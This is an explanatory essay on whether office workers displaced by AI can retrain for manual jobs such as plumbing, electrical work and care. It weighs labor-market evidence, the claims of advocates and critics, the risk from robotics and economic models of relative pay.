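# Can Displaced Knowledge Workers Move into Manual Jobs? Physical, Health and Training Limits under AI Automation

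## The advice to learn a trade, and whom it concerns

People who lose office jobs to artificial intelligence (AI), or fear they will, often hear that they should learn a trade. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from text, now write reports, answer customers and produce software, but wiring a house or lifting a patient out of bed takes a body. The argument is that physical work should therefore take longer to automate, and that people whose desk work disappears could move into it.

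The advice concerns knowledge workers, people whose pay comes mainly from handling information, including data-entry clerks as well as lawyers and programmers. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the work has gone, not because of their own conduct. Clerks who lose their jobs when an insurer closes its claims desk are displaced, but a clerk who resigns or is fired for theft is not. A manual job is one done mainly with the body.

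### The assumption beneath the advice

Telling a displaced knowledge worker to learn a trade assumes that a person who can no longer sell office work can sell physical work instead. For that to be true, the person must be physically able to do the job, afford and pass the training, and find an employer within reach who has an opening. Once hired, they must stay healthy, since a back injury in the second year can force them out of the trade. The job must also last long enough to repay the cost of entering it, which depends on the worker's age and on how soon robots can do the same work.

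These conditions form a chain, so their probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(able) × P(trained) × P(hired) × P(healthy) × P(job lasts)

where each term is the chance of meeting that condition for people who have met all the earlier ones. Suppose each stood at 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, and only one person in three would complete the move, although most people would pass any single step. The multiplication can also mislead in the gloomy direction. Someone fit enough to start roofing at 50 is probably less likely than the average 50-year-old to be hurt doing it, so rates for the whole population, multiplied together, would make the odds look worse than they are.

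If training costs C in fees and lost pay and then raises yearly earnings by G, the worker breaks even after C/G years, ignoring interest. For example, a worker who spends $60,000 and gains $10,000 a year breaks even in six years. A four-year apprenticeship leaves 36 working years before age 65 if begun at 25, but only 11 if begun at 50. G is the gain over what the person would earn without retraining, which may be much less than the old office salary if that job no longer exists. Retraining can therefore be worthwhile even if the new trade pays less than the old job did.

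### Three kinds of manual job

Advice to "learn a trade" often lumps together jobs that have little in common except that they are physical. The skilled trades, such as electrician, plumber and welder, require long training and often a license. Apprentices in licensed trades spend several years in paid on-the-job training, along with classroom hours. The work involves kneeling, climbing, reaching overhead and working in cramped spaces, though experienced tradespeople also spend much of the day on diagnosis and planning. In the United States, these jobs generally pay more than other physical jobs.

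Hands-on care involves different physical work. Nursing assistants and home care aides lift, turn and steady people, who are heavier than most boxes and may move without warning. Aides can usually qualify within weeks, but they earn little. Registered nurses earn far more but need years of schooling first. Some people who expect AI to shrink office employment look beyond the trades. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

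Less skilled manual work, such as warehousing and cleaning, is the quickest to enter, often after a few days of instruction. Its physical burden comes from repetition and pace as much as from weight, and the pay is again low. A displaced paralegal who needs an income next month can probably find one sooner in a warehouse or care home than as an electrician. Most of the manual jobs that might pay close to the old salary take years to reach. A claim that manual jobs are open to displaced office workers is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies which jobs.

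### Why offices are exposed first

Earlier waves of automation hit factories hardest. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that each additional industrial robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Some office jobs were affected too. Routine jobs, which include clerks and secretaries as well as machine operators, fell as a share of US employment in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and that share never recovered. But managers, lawyers and programmers were largely safe, and a degree looked like good protection.

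Language models reversed the order. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Indices of exposure to AI now mostly agree on how occupations rank. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of AI and the returns to schooling, compares two indices, and both place management, business, legal and computer occupations at the top and manual and service occupations at the bottom.

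Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics or the board game Go, are often easy for machines, while things almost everyone does without thinking, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for them. One proposed explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception for far longer than abstract reasoning, so human physical skills are already close to their best and hard to match.

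Schaal quantified this idea by having a language model score about 19,000 work tasks on how much human performance varies, how much unwritten know-how the task needs, how much digital data exists to learn from, and how far the brain's methods surpass those of artificial networks. Management and the sciences were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. This is not independent proof that the trades are safe, because the scoring rules already assume that physical work is hard to automate. The scores agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.72) with an index built on a different principle, though a language model did much of the rating there too.

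The ranking reverses for robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, found the highest exposure in construction, farming, transportation and production, and they treat their scores as an upper bound on what robots might affect. Current robots fall well short of that bound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that they are typically three to ten times slower than people, and that the main obstacle is weak transfer to new tasks and settings. The advice to learn a trade in effect assumes that robots will lag for the rest of a person's working life.

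### What exposure measures

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with, not a measure of jobs lost. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on modernizing college curricula, distinguishes four terms that people often confuse. Exposure means that an occupation relies on abilities that AI is advancing. Automation means that AI takes over particular tasks, and augmentation means that it makes the person doing them more productive. Displacement is the net fall in demand for labor after the other effects have played out. An accountant with high exposure may lose the job or serve twice as many clients.

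Even the share of exposed tasks depends heavily on whether one counts what AI could do or what people use it for. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated each task 1 if a language model alone could let a worker do it in half the time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. By that standard, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are exposed, and 90% in office and administrative ones. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a stricter measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if a language model could feasibly do it and it turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If workers spent half their time on tasks that Claude automates, a quarter on tasks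 where it assists and a quarter on tasks for which it isn't used, their occupation would score 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5%.

On this measure, coverage in computer and mathematical occupations drops from 94% to 33%. Programmers score highest, at 75%, and data-entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. The measure includes use of only one company's product, so it excludes what people do with rival systems, and scores will rise as use spreads.

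### What has happened to office jobs so far

By the end of 2026 AI had not displaced US knowledge workers in large numbers. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of payrolls, which is a historically low rate. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the history of the series according to Goldman Sachs. But employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

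Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in the same month, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They attributed 28% of the November cuts, roughly 21,000 jobs, to AI, though cuts for the year to date were still 41% below those of 2025 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Such attributions deserve some suspicion. A review by Brookings, the Washington research institute, points out that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic.

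Hiring gives a clearer signal than layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

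It is unsettled how much of this AI caused, and the three economists present their findings as descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they report that this mismatch is mainly in education, health care and public administration. A simple interest-rate explanation is less likely because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and because the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

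Studies of unemployment find much less. Anthropic's researchers compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those at zero exposure and found no significant difference in unemployment since late 2022, using a method that could detect a gap of about one percentage point. But they found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had dropped 14% from its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant result. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not searching for one. Both kinds of result can be right, because a graduate whom no software firm hires may go back to school or take a job in a shop, and would not be counted as unemployed in either case.

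Two studies from November 2026 strengthen the case that AI affects employment through hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) linked 34.8 million job postings to a measure of how closely each firm's share price moves with the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A firm one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the fall was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Fewer postings may not mean fewer jobs, however, and share prices may reflect other troubles at the same firms. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and its partner RAISE US estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would have produced. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers allow that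 higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

Most of the people behind these numbers are not displaced workers in the strict sense. A 23-year-old who never got a junior analyst job has not lost one, and would enter a trade as a first career with decades left to repay the training. The advice is harder to follow for a 50-year-old claims adjuster with a mortgage, but payroll records so far show little damage to experienced workers. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre have separately studied how well such workers could cope with a job loss.

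For older knowledge workers, the question is still partly what they could do if job losses came. Forecasts differ a good deal. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) draws on three levels of AI disruption to the US job market that Anthropic set out in September 2026, and reports that losses on that scale could come within four years. The labor economist Guy Berger expects no lasting mass unemployment but does expect costly moves for the people affected (Berger, 2026, *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers, and finds that most of the employment losses from automation occur during recessions. If that pattern holds, many office workers would look for manual jobs in the same few months, just as builders are laying people off.

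## The case that displaced knowledge workers can move into manual jobs

The people who recommend manual work most prominently are company executives, a computer scientist and a few journalists. Most of them are addressing teenagers, graduates or parents, so anyone making the case for a displaced 50-year-old has to rely on advice meant for younger people.

### What the advocates have said

In June 2025 the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, what people should do about their careers in a world of superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at almost everything. Hinton replied that it would be a long time before AI was "as good at physical manipulation as us", and that "a good bet would be to be a plumber", according to the transcript from Singju Post. He expects AI to take over routine office work much sooner. His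 niece, who answers complaints to a health service, used to spend 25 minutes on each letter and now spends five checking a chatbot's draft, so the service needs a fifth as many people to answer the same number of letters. Hinton offered plumbing as general career advice, and only for a limited time. He guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, and he expects AI to be better than people at everything by then, including plumbing.

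Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, expects AI to raise demand for skilled trades. In September 2025 he told Britain's Channel 4 News that building AI's data centers would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, and that the skilled trades would be "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year" (Fore, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands' of new jobs*). In May 2026 he told graduates of Carnegie Mellon University, "Electricians, plumbers, iron workers, technicians, builders—this is your time" (Fortune, 2026). But Huang doesn't expect many displaced office workers. *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (Leib, 2026), Nvidia's own account of the speech, gives his reasoning: AI automates tasks and elevates workers, so a radiologist who no longer has to read scans still cares for patients.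 In late August 2026 he added that white-collar jobs weren't going anywhere soon. His prediction of a boom in the trades is therefore not advice to laid-off office workers to join them. He also has a stake in that boom, since Nvidia's chips fill the data centers and the company has committed up to $105 billion toward a single one in Ohio.

Jim Farley, who runs Ford, comes closer to linking the two halves of the argument. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in summer 2025, he predicted that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States (Ma, 2025). He contrasts them with what he calls the essential economy, businesses that move, build or fix things, which he says are short of people. But his question at Aspen was about the next generation: "Is that really where we want all of our kids to go?" His remedies are vocational schools and apprenticeships. Farley himself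 moved from manual work into business. In *The Essential Economy's Productivity Gap Should Worry Us All* (Farley, 2025), he describes paying his way through business school by sewing car interiors and rebuilding engines at a restoration shop.

In "Time to Consider Becoming a Bricklayer" (The Atlantic, October 2026), Annie Lowrey advises teenagers to be skeptical of college, avoid big loans for a career in translation or graphic design, and consider blue-collar jobs that offer promotion, though she still thinks college brings most students a large gain in earnings. Her main evidence, quoted by Alter (2026) in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, is that demand for "20-something legal associates and HR assistants" has collapsed while demand for pipe fitters and crane operators of the same age has soared. She adds that, for the first time in recent history, high-school graduates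 have shorter spells without work than college graduates. Scott Shelar (2026) makes a similar pitch to school-leavers in a newspaper column, *Gen Z aka 'Generation Toolbelt' made it cool to embrace skilled trades*, promising them job offers above $50,000 and no student debt.

Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* compares the 40 occupations most vulnerable to language models on a Microsoft list, which employ about 11 million people, with the 40 least vulnerable, which employ about 5.5 million, and remarks that the extra people "have to go somewhere". It calls for a national training effort that would include "mid-career folks forced into a pivot". It also quotes Mike Rowe, a television host whose foundation pays for trade scholarships, as saying "AI's coming for the coders. They're not coming for the welders." According to *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (Smith, 2026), his foundation advertises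 "AI-proof six-figure jobs".

*She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) reports that trade apprenticeships are already attracting people with degrees. One of them, Ashley Baukman, is training at the Electrical Trades Center in Columbus, Ohio.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise, that physical work resists automation, is sound for language models. A chatbot can explain how to clear a drain, but a person still has to do it. How long the premise will hold for robots is a separate question, and Hinton gave no figures to support his judgment that it will be a "long time".

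Employers need manual workers both to build data centers and their power supply and to replace those who retire. Goldman Sachs expects the United States to need 500,000 more workers for this construction, according to Fortune (2026), but that demand can disappear quickly. A large data center employs up to 1,500 workers during construction and about 50 permanent staff afterwards, according to Fore's *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang says electricians and plumbers will be needed*, so construction crews keep their jobs only if companies keep starting new sites. Huang's yearly doubling cannot last long either, since 100,000 tradespeople doubling every year would become 3.2 million after five years. Demand from retirements is steadier, because pipes and wiring in existing buildings need repair whatever happens to AI investment. A worker choosing a trade at 50 would do well to prefer one that depends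 on repairs.

Advocates also point out that trades pay well and that apprentices earn while they learn. Both claims are true of many jobs, but pay during training can be very low. Arshad (2025) reports in *Gen Z is open minded about blue-collar work* that Joe Mahon of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis has found that employers may offer trainees as little as $11 an hour. That is $22,000 over a full-time year of 2,000 hours. An 18-year-old who lives with parents may manage on it, but a claims adjuster with a mortgage would lose most of an office salary until the training ended.

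The most useful claim for office workers is that many trades depend more on thinking than on physical strength. Clinton Crawford, a 55-year-old automotive technician in Arkansas whom Arshad interviewed, describes his work as understanding complicated systems and explaining them to customers. An electrician has to know the electrical code, find out why a circuit keeps failing, and persuade a homeowner that the cheap repair is a bad idea. Claims adjusters also read rules, look for causes and give people unwelcome news, so they would bring experience to the job that a school-leaver lacks.

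That claim is in tension with the first premise, because language models can help with diagnosis, codes and customer messages. The more of a plumber's day these tasks take up, the less the job's physical side protects it from AI. Both premises can hold only if AI takes over some of the thinking and plumbers stay in demand for the rest, and showing that requires an economic argument.

Finally, advocates appeal to history. Huang told Fox Business that revolutionary technologies have always eliminated some jobs and created many new ones. Hinton accepts that this was true of bank tellers, many of whom kept their jobs and did more interesting work after cash machines arrived, but he thinks AI is closer to the machines that replaced human muscle in the Industrial Revolution. He asks what new intellectual work would be left if AI can do all the routine kind. The historical argument is stronger for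 manual jobs than for new office jobs, because the manual occupations already exist. But total employment can recover without anyone changing occupation. If clerks retire early and their children become electricians, employment may recover, but that doesn't show that a clerk can become an electrician.

### Why cheap thinking could raise the pay of physical work

Economists call two things complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one makes the other more valuable. Repairing a boiler takes both thinking (finding the fault, checking the rules, writing the quote) and manual work. If AI does the thinking for almost nothing, repairs become cheaper and customers order more of them. Each repair still needs someone to do the manual work, so the supply of workers who can do it limits how many repairs get done, and those workers can charge more for it.

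A standard textbook formula shows how large the effect could be:

w_m / w_c = k × (C / M)^(1/σ)

Here w_m and w_c are the hourly pay of manual and cognitive work, C is all the cognitive work that people and AI do, M is all the manual work, and k is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can use one kind of work in place of the other. If AI doubles C and M stays the same, manual pay rises relative to cognitive pay. It quadruples if substitution is hard (σ = 0.5) and rises 41% if substitution is easy (σ = 2).

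But newcomers lower manual pay relative to cognitive pay, because every office worker who becomes a plumber adds to M. If the manual workforce grows by 10%, this relative pay falls by about 17% when σ is 0.5 and by about 5% when σ is 2. The low σ that makes physical work most valuable also makes its pay most sensitive to newcomers.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, put the same idea into a model of tax policy. Their economy has two types of people, one better at cognitive work and the other at manual work, and nobody can change type. It produces goods from both kinds of labor, traditional capital such as machines and buildings, and AI. The economists assume that more traditional capital raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay and that more AI lowers it. The government allocates work and income to make people as well off as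 possible overall, while ensuring that neither type would do better under the arrangement meant for the other.

A numerical example, not taken from the paper, shows how this condition works. Suppose manual workers earn $20 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year, for $40,000, while cognitive workers earn $40 an hour. A cognitive worker could match the manual worker's income in 1,000 hours, so the temptation to pose as a manual worker is strong, and the government has to design taxes around it. If AI pushes cognitive pay down to $16 an hour, matching $40,000 would take 2,500 hours, and the temptation disappears. Manual workers are then the better-paid group, and they could match the $32,000 a cognitive worker earns in 2,000 hours by working only 1,600.

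In the model, the best policy is to tax traditional capital and subsidize AI until the ranking reverses, then to tax AI and subsidize traditional capital and manual work. Growiec and colleagues describe the reversal as the moment when cognitive workers "may find it optimal to seek manual jobs". A universal basic income would not change these results.

The phrase overstates what the model shows. Worker types are fixed, so no cognitive worker ever takes a manual job, and the model leaves out age, health and training. It also assumes that cognitive pay falls relative to manual pay, though the paper cites evidence for this, including a study of European regions. The model does give a clear account of the incentive to switch. A lawyer might want to become an electrician because electricians' pay has risen sharply, or only because lawyers' pay has fallen sharply. The second case matches the situation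 of many displaced workers and doesn't require a boom in the trades.

### AI that directs human hands

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expect AI to direct human workers before robots take over the physical work. A newcomer with a camera and an earpiece could show an AI system the inside of a fuse box and hear which wire to test next. If the AI supplies the knowledge, a trade that now takes years to learn might take months.

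Such guidance would improve the odds of a career change because more people would get through training, and they would lose less pay while doing so. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes small models that would suit this purpose. Each would be an expert in one field and run on a smartphone, so a plumber could use one in a basement with no signal. The paper suggests they could make every worker more productive, "from technicians to physicians". But the proposal is partly meant to move computing out of data centers, where Huang expects the new electricians to find work. If it succeeded, newcomers would find the trades easier to enter, but one of the main reasons for hiring them would weaken.

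Both works are arguments about what could happen. A trial could test them by giving some novices an AI guide and others an ordinary manual, then comparing how much of their work passed inspection and how long it took. Workers in manual jobs still make little use of AI. Fortune (2025) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which blue-collar workers used AI for about 4% of their weekly hours. Farley wants AI to "supercharge" front-line workers, according to Semafor, but concedes that new technology has a poor record of making them more productive and that earlier automation took jobs out of the essential economy.

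Older inventions have already reduced the skill that trades require, with mixed results for tradespeople. Alter says flexible plastic pipe and snap-on fittings have cut the time and skill needed to join pipes, though he still counts plumbing as skilled work. He worries more about electricians, because low-voltage lighting systems that plug together like computer cables could mean fewer electricians with less training. AI guidance might do the same on a larger scale, making trades easier to enter but also reducing the scarcity of workers that keeps wages high. A displaced worker could still gain overall, since a $25-an-hour job that is easy to enter may be worth more than a $50-an-hour job that is out of reach, but would not earn the advertised six-figure salary.

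Guidance also does not change licensing rules. Where the law requires several years of supervised work before a person may wire a house alone, faster learners must still complete those years unless the law changes.

### Advice at 18 and advice at 50

Huang, Farley, Lowrey and Shelar all address people starting their careers, or their parents, and Hinton was giving general career advice. Of the sources that make the case, only Axios mentions mid-career workers, and it presents their retraining as something the country has yet to organize. So the usual evidence for the advice, such as Lowrey's figures on workers in their twenties, does not apply to a 50-year-old without further argument.

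One part of the case is stronger for older workers, because robots that arrive late would affect fewer of their working years. Suppose two people, aged 18 and 50, begin a four-year apprenticeship at the end of 2026 and plan to retire at 65. Hinton guesses that superintelligence will arrive between 2035 and 2045. The younger apprentice would qualify at 22 and have 43 working years, 5 to 15 of them before superintelligence. The older one would qualify at 54 and have 11 working years, with at least 5 and possibly all of them before superintelligence.

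AI guidance would also help the older apprentice more. If it cut the training from four years to two, both apprentices would gain two working years, which would add 18% to the 50-year-old's 11 years and about 5% to the 18-year-old's 43. Both calculations assume that the 50-year-old can do the work until 65.

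## Three arguments against the advice

A 50-year-old apprentice gets those 11 working years only if their body and savings last and the training works out. Some critics think most displaced office workers won't meet these conditions. Others expect robots to take over the trades before a late career change has paid for itself. A third group thinks most knowledge workers should look for work that uses what they already know. Few of these critics reject the trades outright, and several think the advice is sound for teenagers.

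### Few people can make the move

Jennifer Schwab Wangers writes about people in mid-career in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, an August 2026 Kiplinger column. She is president of Learning Source, which sells products to career and technical education programs, so she has no obvious reason to understate the value of trade training. But her company might gain from the broader support for workers she recommends.

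Wangers accepts that the country needs more electricians and heating and air-conditioning technicians, but her main objection is financial. In many areas a new heating and air-conditioning technician earns $20 to $25 an hour, or $40,000 to $50,000 for a year of full-time work. Someone who spent 15 years reaching a six-figure salary would lose at least half of it while still owing any debts they took on because they earned that much. She adds that losing a profession also means losing a routine and a social identity, and that white-collar workers tend to blame themselves for being out of work. Companies pay for some trade programs, but they set them up to fill shortages, not to absorb large numbers of laid-off professionals. Wangers therefore wants retraining to come with temporary income support, counseling and help finding a job.

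The technician's job would pay at least $10,000 a year more than a shop job at $15 an hour ($30,000 a year), though a household with a large mortgage may be unable to live on either income.

She says little about the body beyond calling the trades physically demanding. Jesse Smith, who began as a construction apprentice more than 30 years ago, makes the physical argument. At 20 he broke both heels in an accident at work. Surgeons rebuilt the right one from four fragments and bone from his hip, and his doctors did not know at first whether he would be permanently disabled. Smith argues that the ordinary work in many trades is dangerous, since roofers die in falls and power line repairers are electrocuted. He thinks that even without an accident, physical jobs wear people down over the years in a way that desk jobs mostly don't. When he was an apprentice, the older men urged him to go back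 to school, in what apprentices called the "look at these hands" lecture.

Smith is writing for young people choosing between college and a trade, but two of his observations also apply to older office workers. When he coaches people through home repairs, he finds them very afraid of getting hurt or breaking something for good. A former accountant would have to unlearn that fear while keeping the caution that electrical work requires. He also points out that the typical blue-collar worker isn't in a skilled trade, and probably delivers parcels for Amazon for about $40,000 a year. An office worker who sets out to become a union electrician could easily end up in a job like that instead.

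Alter calls bricklaying "a terrible job" and cites a study of overexertion injuries that led to days off work. Masons had 105 of these injuries a year per 10,000 full-time workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole. He still thinks Lowrey's advice to teenagers is "probably right". His larger doubt is whether there are enough jobs. By his reading of federal figures, the United States needs about 155,000 new electricians, plumbers and heating and air-conditioning technicians a year. Each year 3.8 million people finish high school, so those trades could take about 4% of them. Even if none of them applied, there would be enough jobs each year for only 1.4% of the 11 million people in the occupations that Axios listed as most vulnerable to language models.

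Alter also suspects that demand for electricians has just fallen. He writes that most new electricians are needed to build data centers, which did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, when many states voted on moratoriums.

Critics of the advice to learn a trade could cite a paper from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, although it is about AI and not that advice. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* reports that workers aged 55 and over are just as exposed to AI as those in mid-career. Exits from highly exposed jobs, such as programming and accounting, have risen since the launch of ChatGPT, but many of these jobs still have lower exit rates than the least exposed jobs, which tend to be more physical. A 55-year-old accountant who moved into manual work would join a group that tends to leave sooner. However, people in physical jobs may also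 differ in schooling, savings and health, so the work itself may not explain the whole gap.

The US National Academies describe research suggesting that older people can learn as well as younger ones when they direct their own study, but often need more time and effort. Slower training would cut into the 50-year-old apprentice's 11 working years.

### Robots will reach manual jobs too

David Reger, who founded and runs the German company Neura Robotics, predicts in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* (August 2026) that machines will take over all physical work within two to five years, with "no exceptions." On that timetable the advice fails for everyone. Someone who began a four-year electrician's apprenticeship at the end of 2026 would qualify at the end of 2030. Robots would be able to do all of an electrician's work by August 2031 at the latest, so the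 new electrician would have at most eight months of work before then.

Reger sells robots, and investors' expectations matter a lot to his company, Neura. In June 2026 Neura announced a funding round of up to $1.4 billion, according to *The list of investors sends a signal* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe. Porsche Newsroom reports that Neura aims to deliver five million robots by 2030 and that prices start at €60,000. Five million robots at that starting price would bring in €300 billion.

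Reger has described a smaller role for robots to an audience of manufacturers. In IIoT World's *Neura Robotics CEO*, he presents them as a remedy for a shortage of 101 million workers by 2030 in China, the European Union and Japan. If each of Neura's five million robots did one person's job, they would fill about 5% of that gap, or about 15% if each worked three shifts a day. According to the same article, only people can yet assemble objects they have not encountered before, though Neura is working on giving robots this ability. Repairs in old buildings depend on it, because a plumber who opens a wall rarely knows exactly what is behind it.

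RethinkX, a research group that forecasts how new technologies overturn industries, predicts a more gradual change. Its *How will my industry be disrupted by AI & Humanoid Robotics?* (2026) describes two parallel waves. AI takes over routine office work, while humanoid robots start with predictable physical tasks, such as those in factories and warehouses, and later move to less predictable ones. Cooking and mechanical repair have little exposure to today's AI, but they are "the ones humanoid robots are designed to reach".

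Huang and Farley cite a shortage of tradespeople as a reason to become one, but RethinkX expects industries with high wages and too few workers to buy robots soonest, because they have the most to gain. An employer can calculate a break-even point much as a worker can. If a €60,000 robot could replace someone who costs €40,000 a year, it would pay for itself in 18 months, ignoring power and maintenance. Higher wages would shorten that period.

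RethinkX gives no dates for particular occupations, and it lists unpredictable physical settings and heavy regulation among the things that will delay robots longest. Both apply to an electrician's work in an old house. RethinkX does draw a comparison with the horse, which went from providing most road travel to a tiny fraction of it in 15 years. If manual work followed the same course from the end of 2026, the two apprentices described earlier would each have 11 working years after qualifying, which is all of the 50-year-old's planned career but only a quarter of the 18-year-old's.

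The group that made the forecast also urges governments to prepare for an economy that hardly needs human labor, and the urgency of that appeal depends on the forecast.

Alter writes that robots could also reach the trades if builders move the work into factories. He cites an Anthropic estimate that AI and robots could do 49.8% of the work in settings designed around machines, but only 1.9% in unstructured settings such as building sites. Only about 5% of US housing is now prefabricated, and Alter wonders whether better robots will raise that share. A bathroom that arrives in one piece needs much less of a plumber's time, even if robots never become able to do plumbing in people's homes.

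### Most would do better close to their old jobs

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, make the case for staying close to the old occupation. Gupta leads AI work at the e-commerce company BigCommerce, and Kumar is at the University at Buffalo. They expect AI agents to take over whole workflows, which endangers more office jobs than the replacement of single tasks would. They score each occupation like this:

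exposure = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × coverage × adoption)

Importance is the task's weight within the job, and the weights add up to 1. Capability is how well AI can do the task, and adoption is how far employers in the region have taken up AI agents by a given year. Coverage is the part of the task that an agent can finish without handing it to a person. It starts at 1 and falls by 25% if the task needs negotiation or counseling, 30% if someone must take legal responsibility, 40% if someone must be physically present, and 20% if the task often involves emergencies or unusual cases. The reductions multiply, so negotiating a legally binding agreement would have a coverage of 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.525, while filing the signed copy might have a coverage of 1.

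The work that AI leaves in an office job tends to need knowledge of the field. Gupta and Kumar describe a senior paralegal who used to spend 70% of her time reviewing documents. She now spends 70% directing an agent that reviews them and 30% on decisions the agent can't make. Gupta and Kumar also identify 17 new kinds of job in overseeing, designing and governing AI systems, and find that these mostly call for subject expertise, sound judgment and the ability to instruct an AI system clearly. The jobs don't require programming. The best route for displaced workers is therefore into "AI-directed versions of the same domain".

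They criticize coding bootcamps and don't discuss the trades. But their reasoning also applies to the trades, because a plumbing apprenticeship would use even less of a paralegal's knowledge than a programming course would. Some general skills may still transfer. An insurance adjuster, for example, could use their experience of finding faults and dealing with customers in electrical work.

By the paper's own figures, many displaced workers would not get one of the new jobs. Gupta and Kumar count about 580,000 workers in the exposed administrative, financial and legal occupations of the San Francisco Bay Area. In their middle scenario, a fifth of them (116,000 people) lose their roles, and new jobs replace 50% to 80% of those lost. That creates 58,000 to 93,000 new jobs and leaves 23,000 to 58,000 people still looking. They chose 50–80% as a plausible range based on earlier waves of automation.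 They also imagine a much harsher case, in which one person checks the work of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaced one bookkeeper, 49 out of 50 would have to find other work.

AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, infers that employers adopting AI will need older workers. It cites an Urban Institute study, based on interviews with business leaders, AI experts and training providers, which concludes that these employers will need critical thinking, ethical oversight and judgment. But an employer could also look for judgment in a lower-paid 35-year-old, and the rise in exits that the Boston College researchers found suggests that some older workers are already leaving the jobs where AARP expects them to be valuable.

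Displaced workers may also not want manual jobs. Neely (2026), in *People are not interchangeable units in an AI workforce redesign (Molly Kinder)*, summarizes an essay by Kinder, who has interviewed dozens of recent graduates and clerical workers about what they might do next. None told her they wanted to retrain for a data center job. Kinder compares the usual advice to an arcade claw machine that picks up a toy and drops it somewhere else. She thinks retraining can work for people who choose it, though, and one of her interviewees is an electrician's apprentice. The summary also cites research by the sociologist Jennie Brand, who finds that displaced workers suffer lasting harm to their well-being even when the new job pays as much as the old one. Part of that harm comes from losing relationships built over a career, and a move within the same field might preserve them.

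### How the objections fit together

Refuting one of these arguments would not make the advice sound. Even if robots stay clumsy for decades, a 35-year-old with savings who passes every physical test could still earn more by checking an AI system's legal work than by laying pipe.

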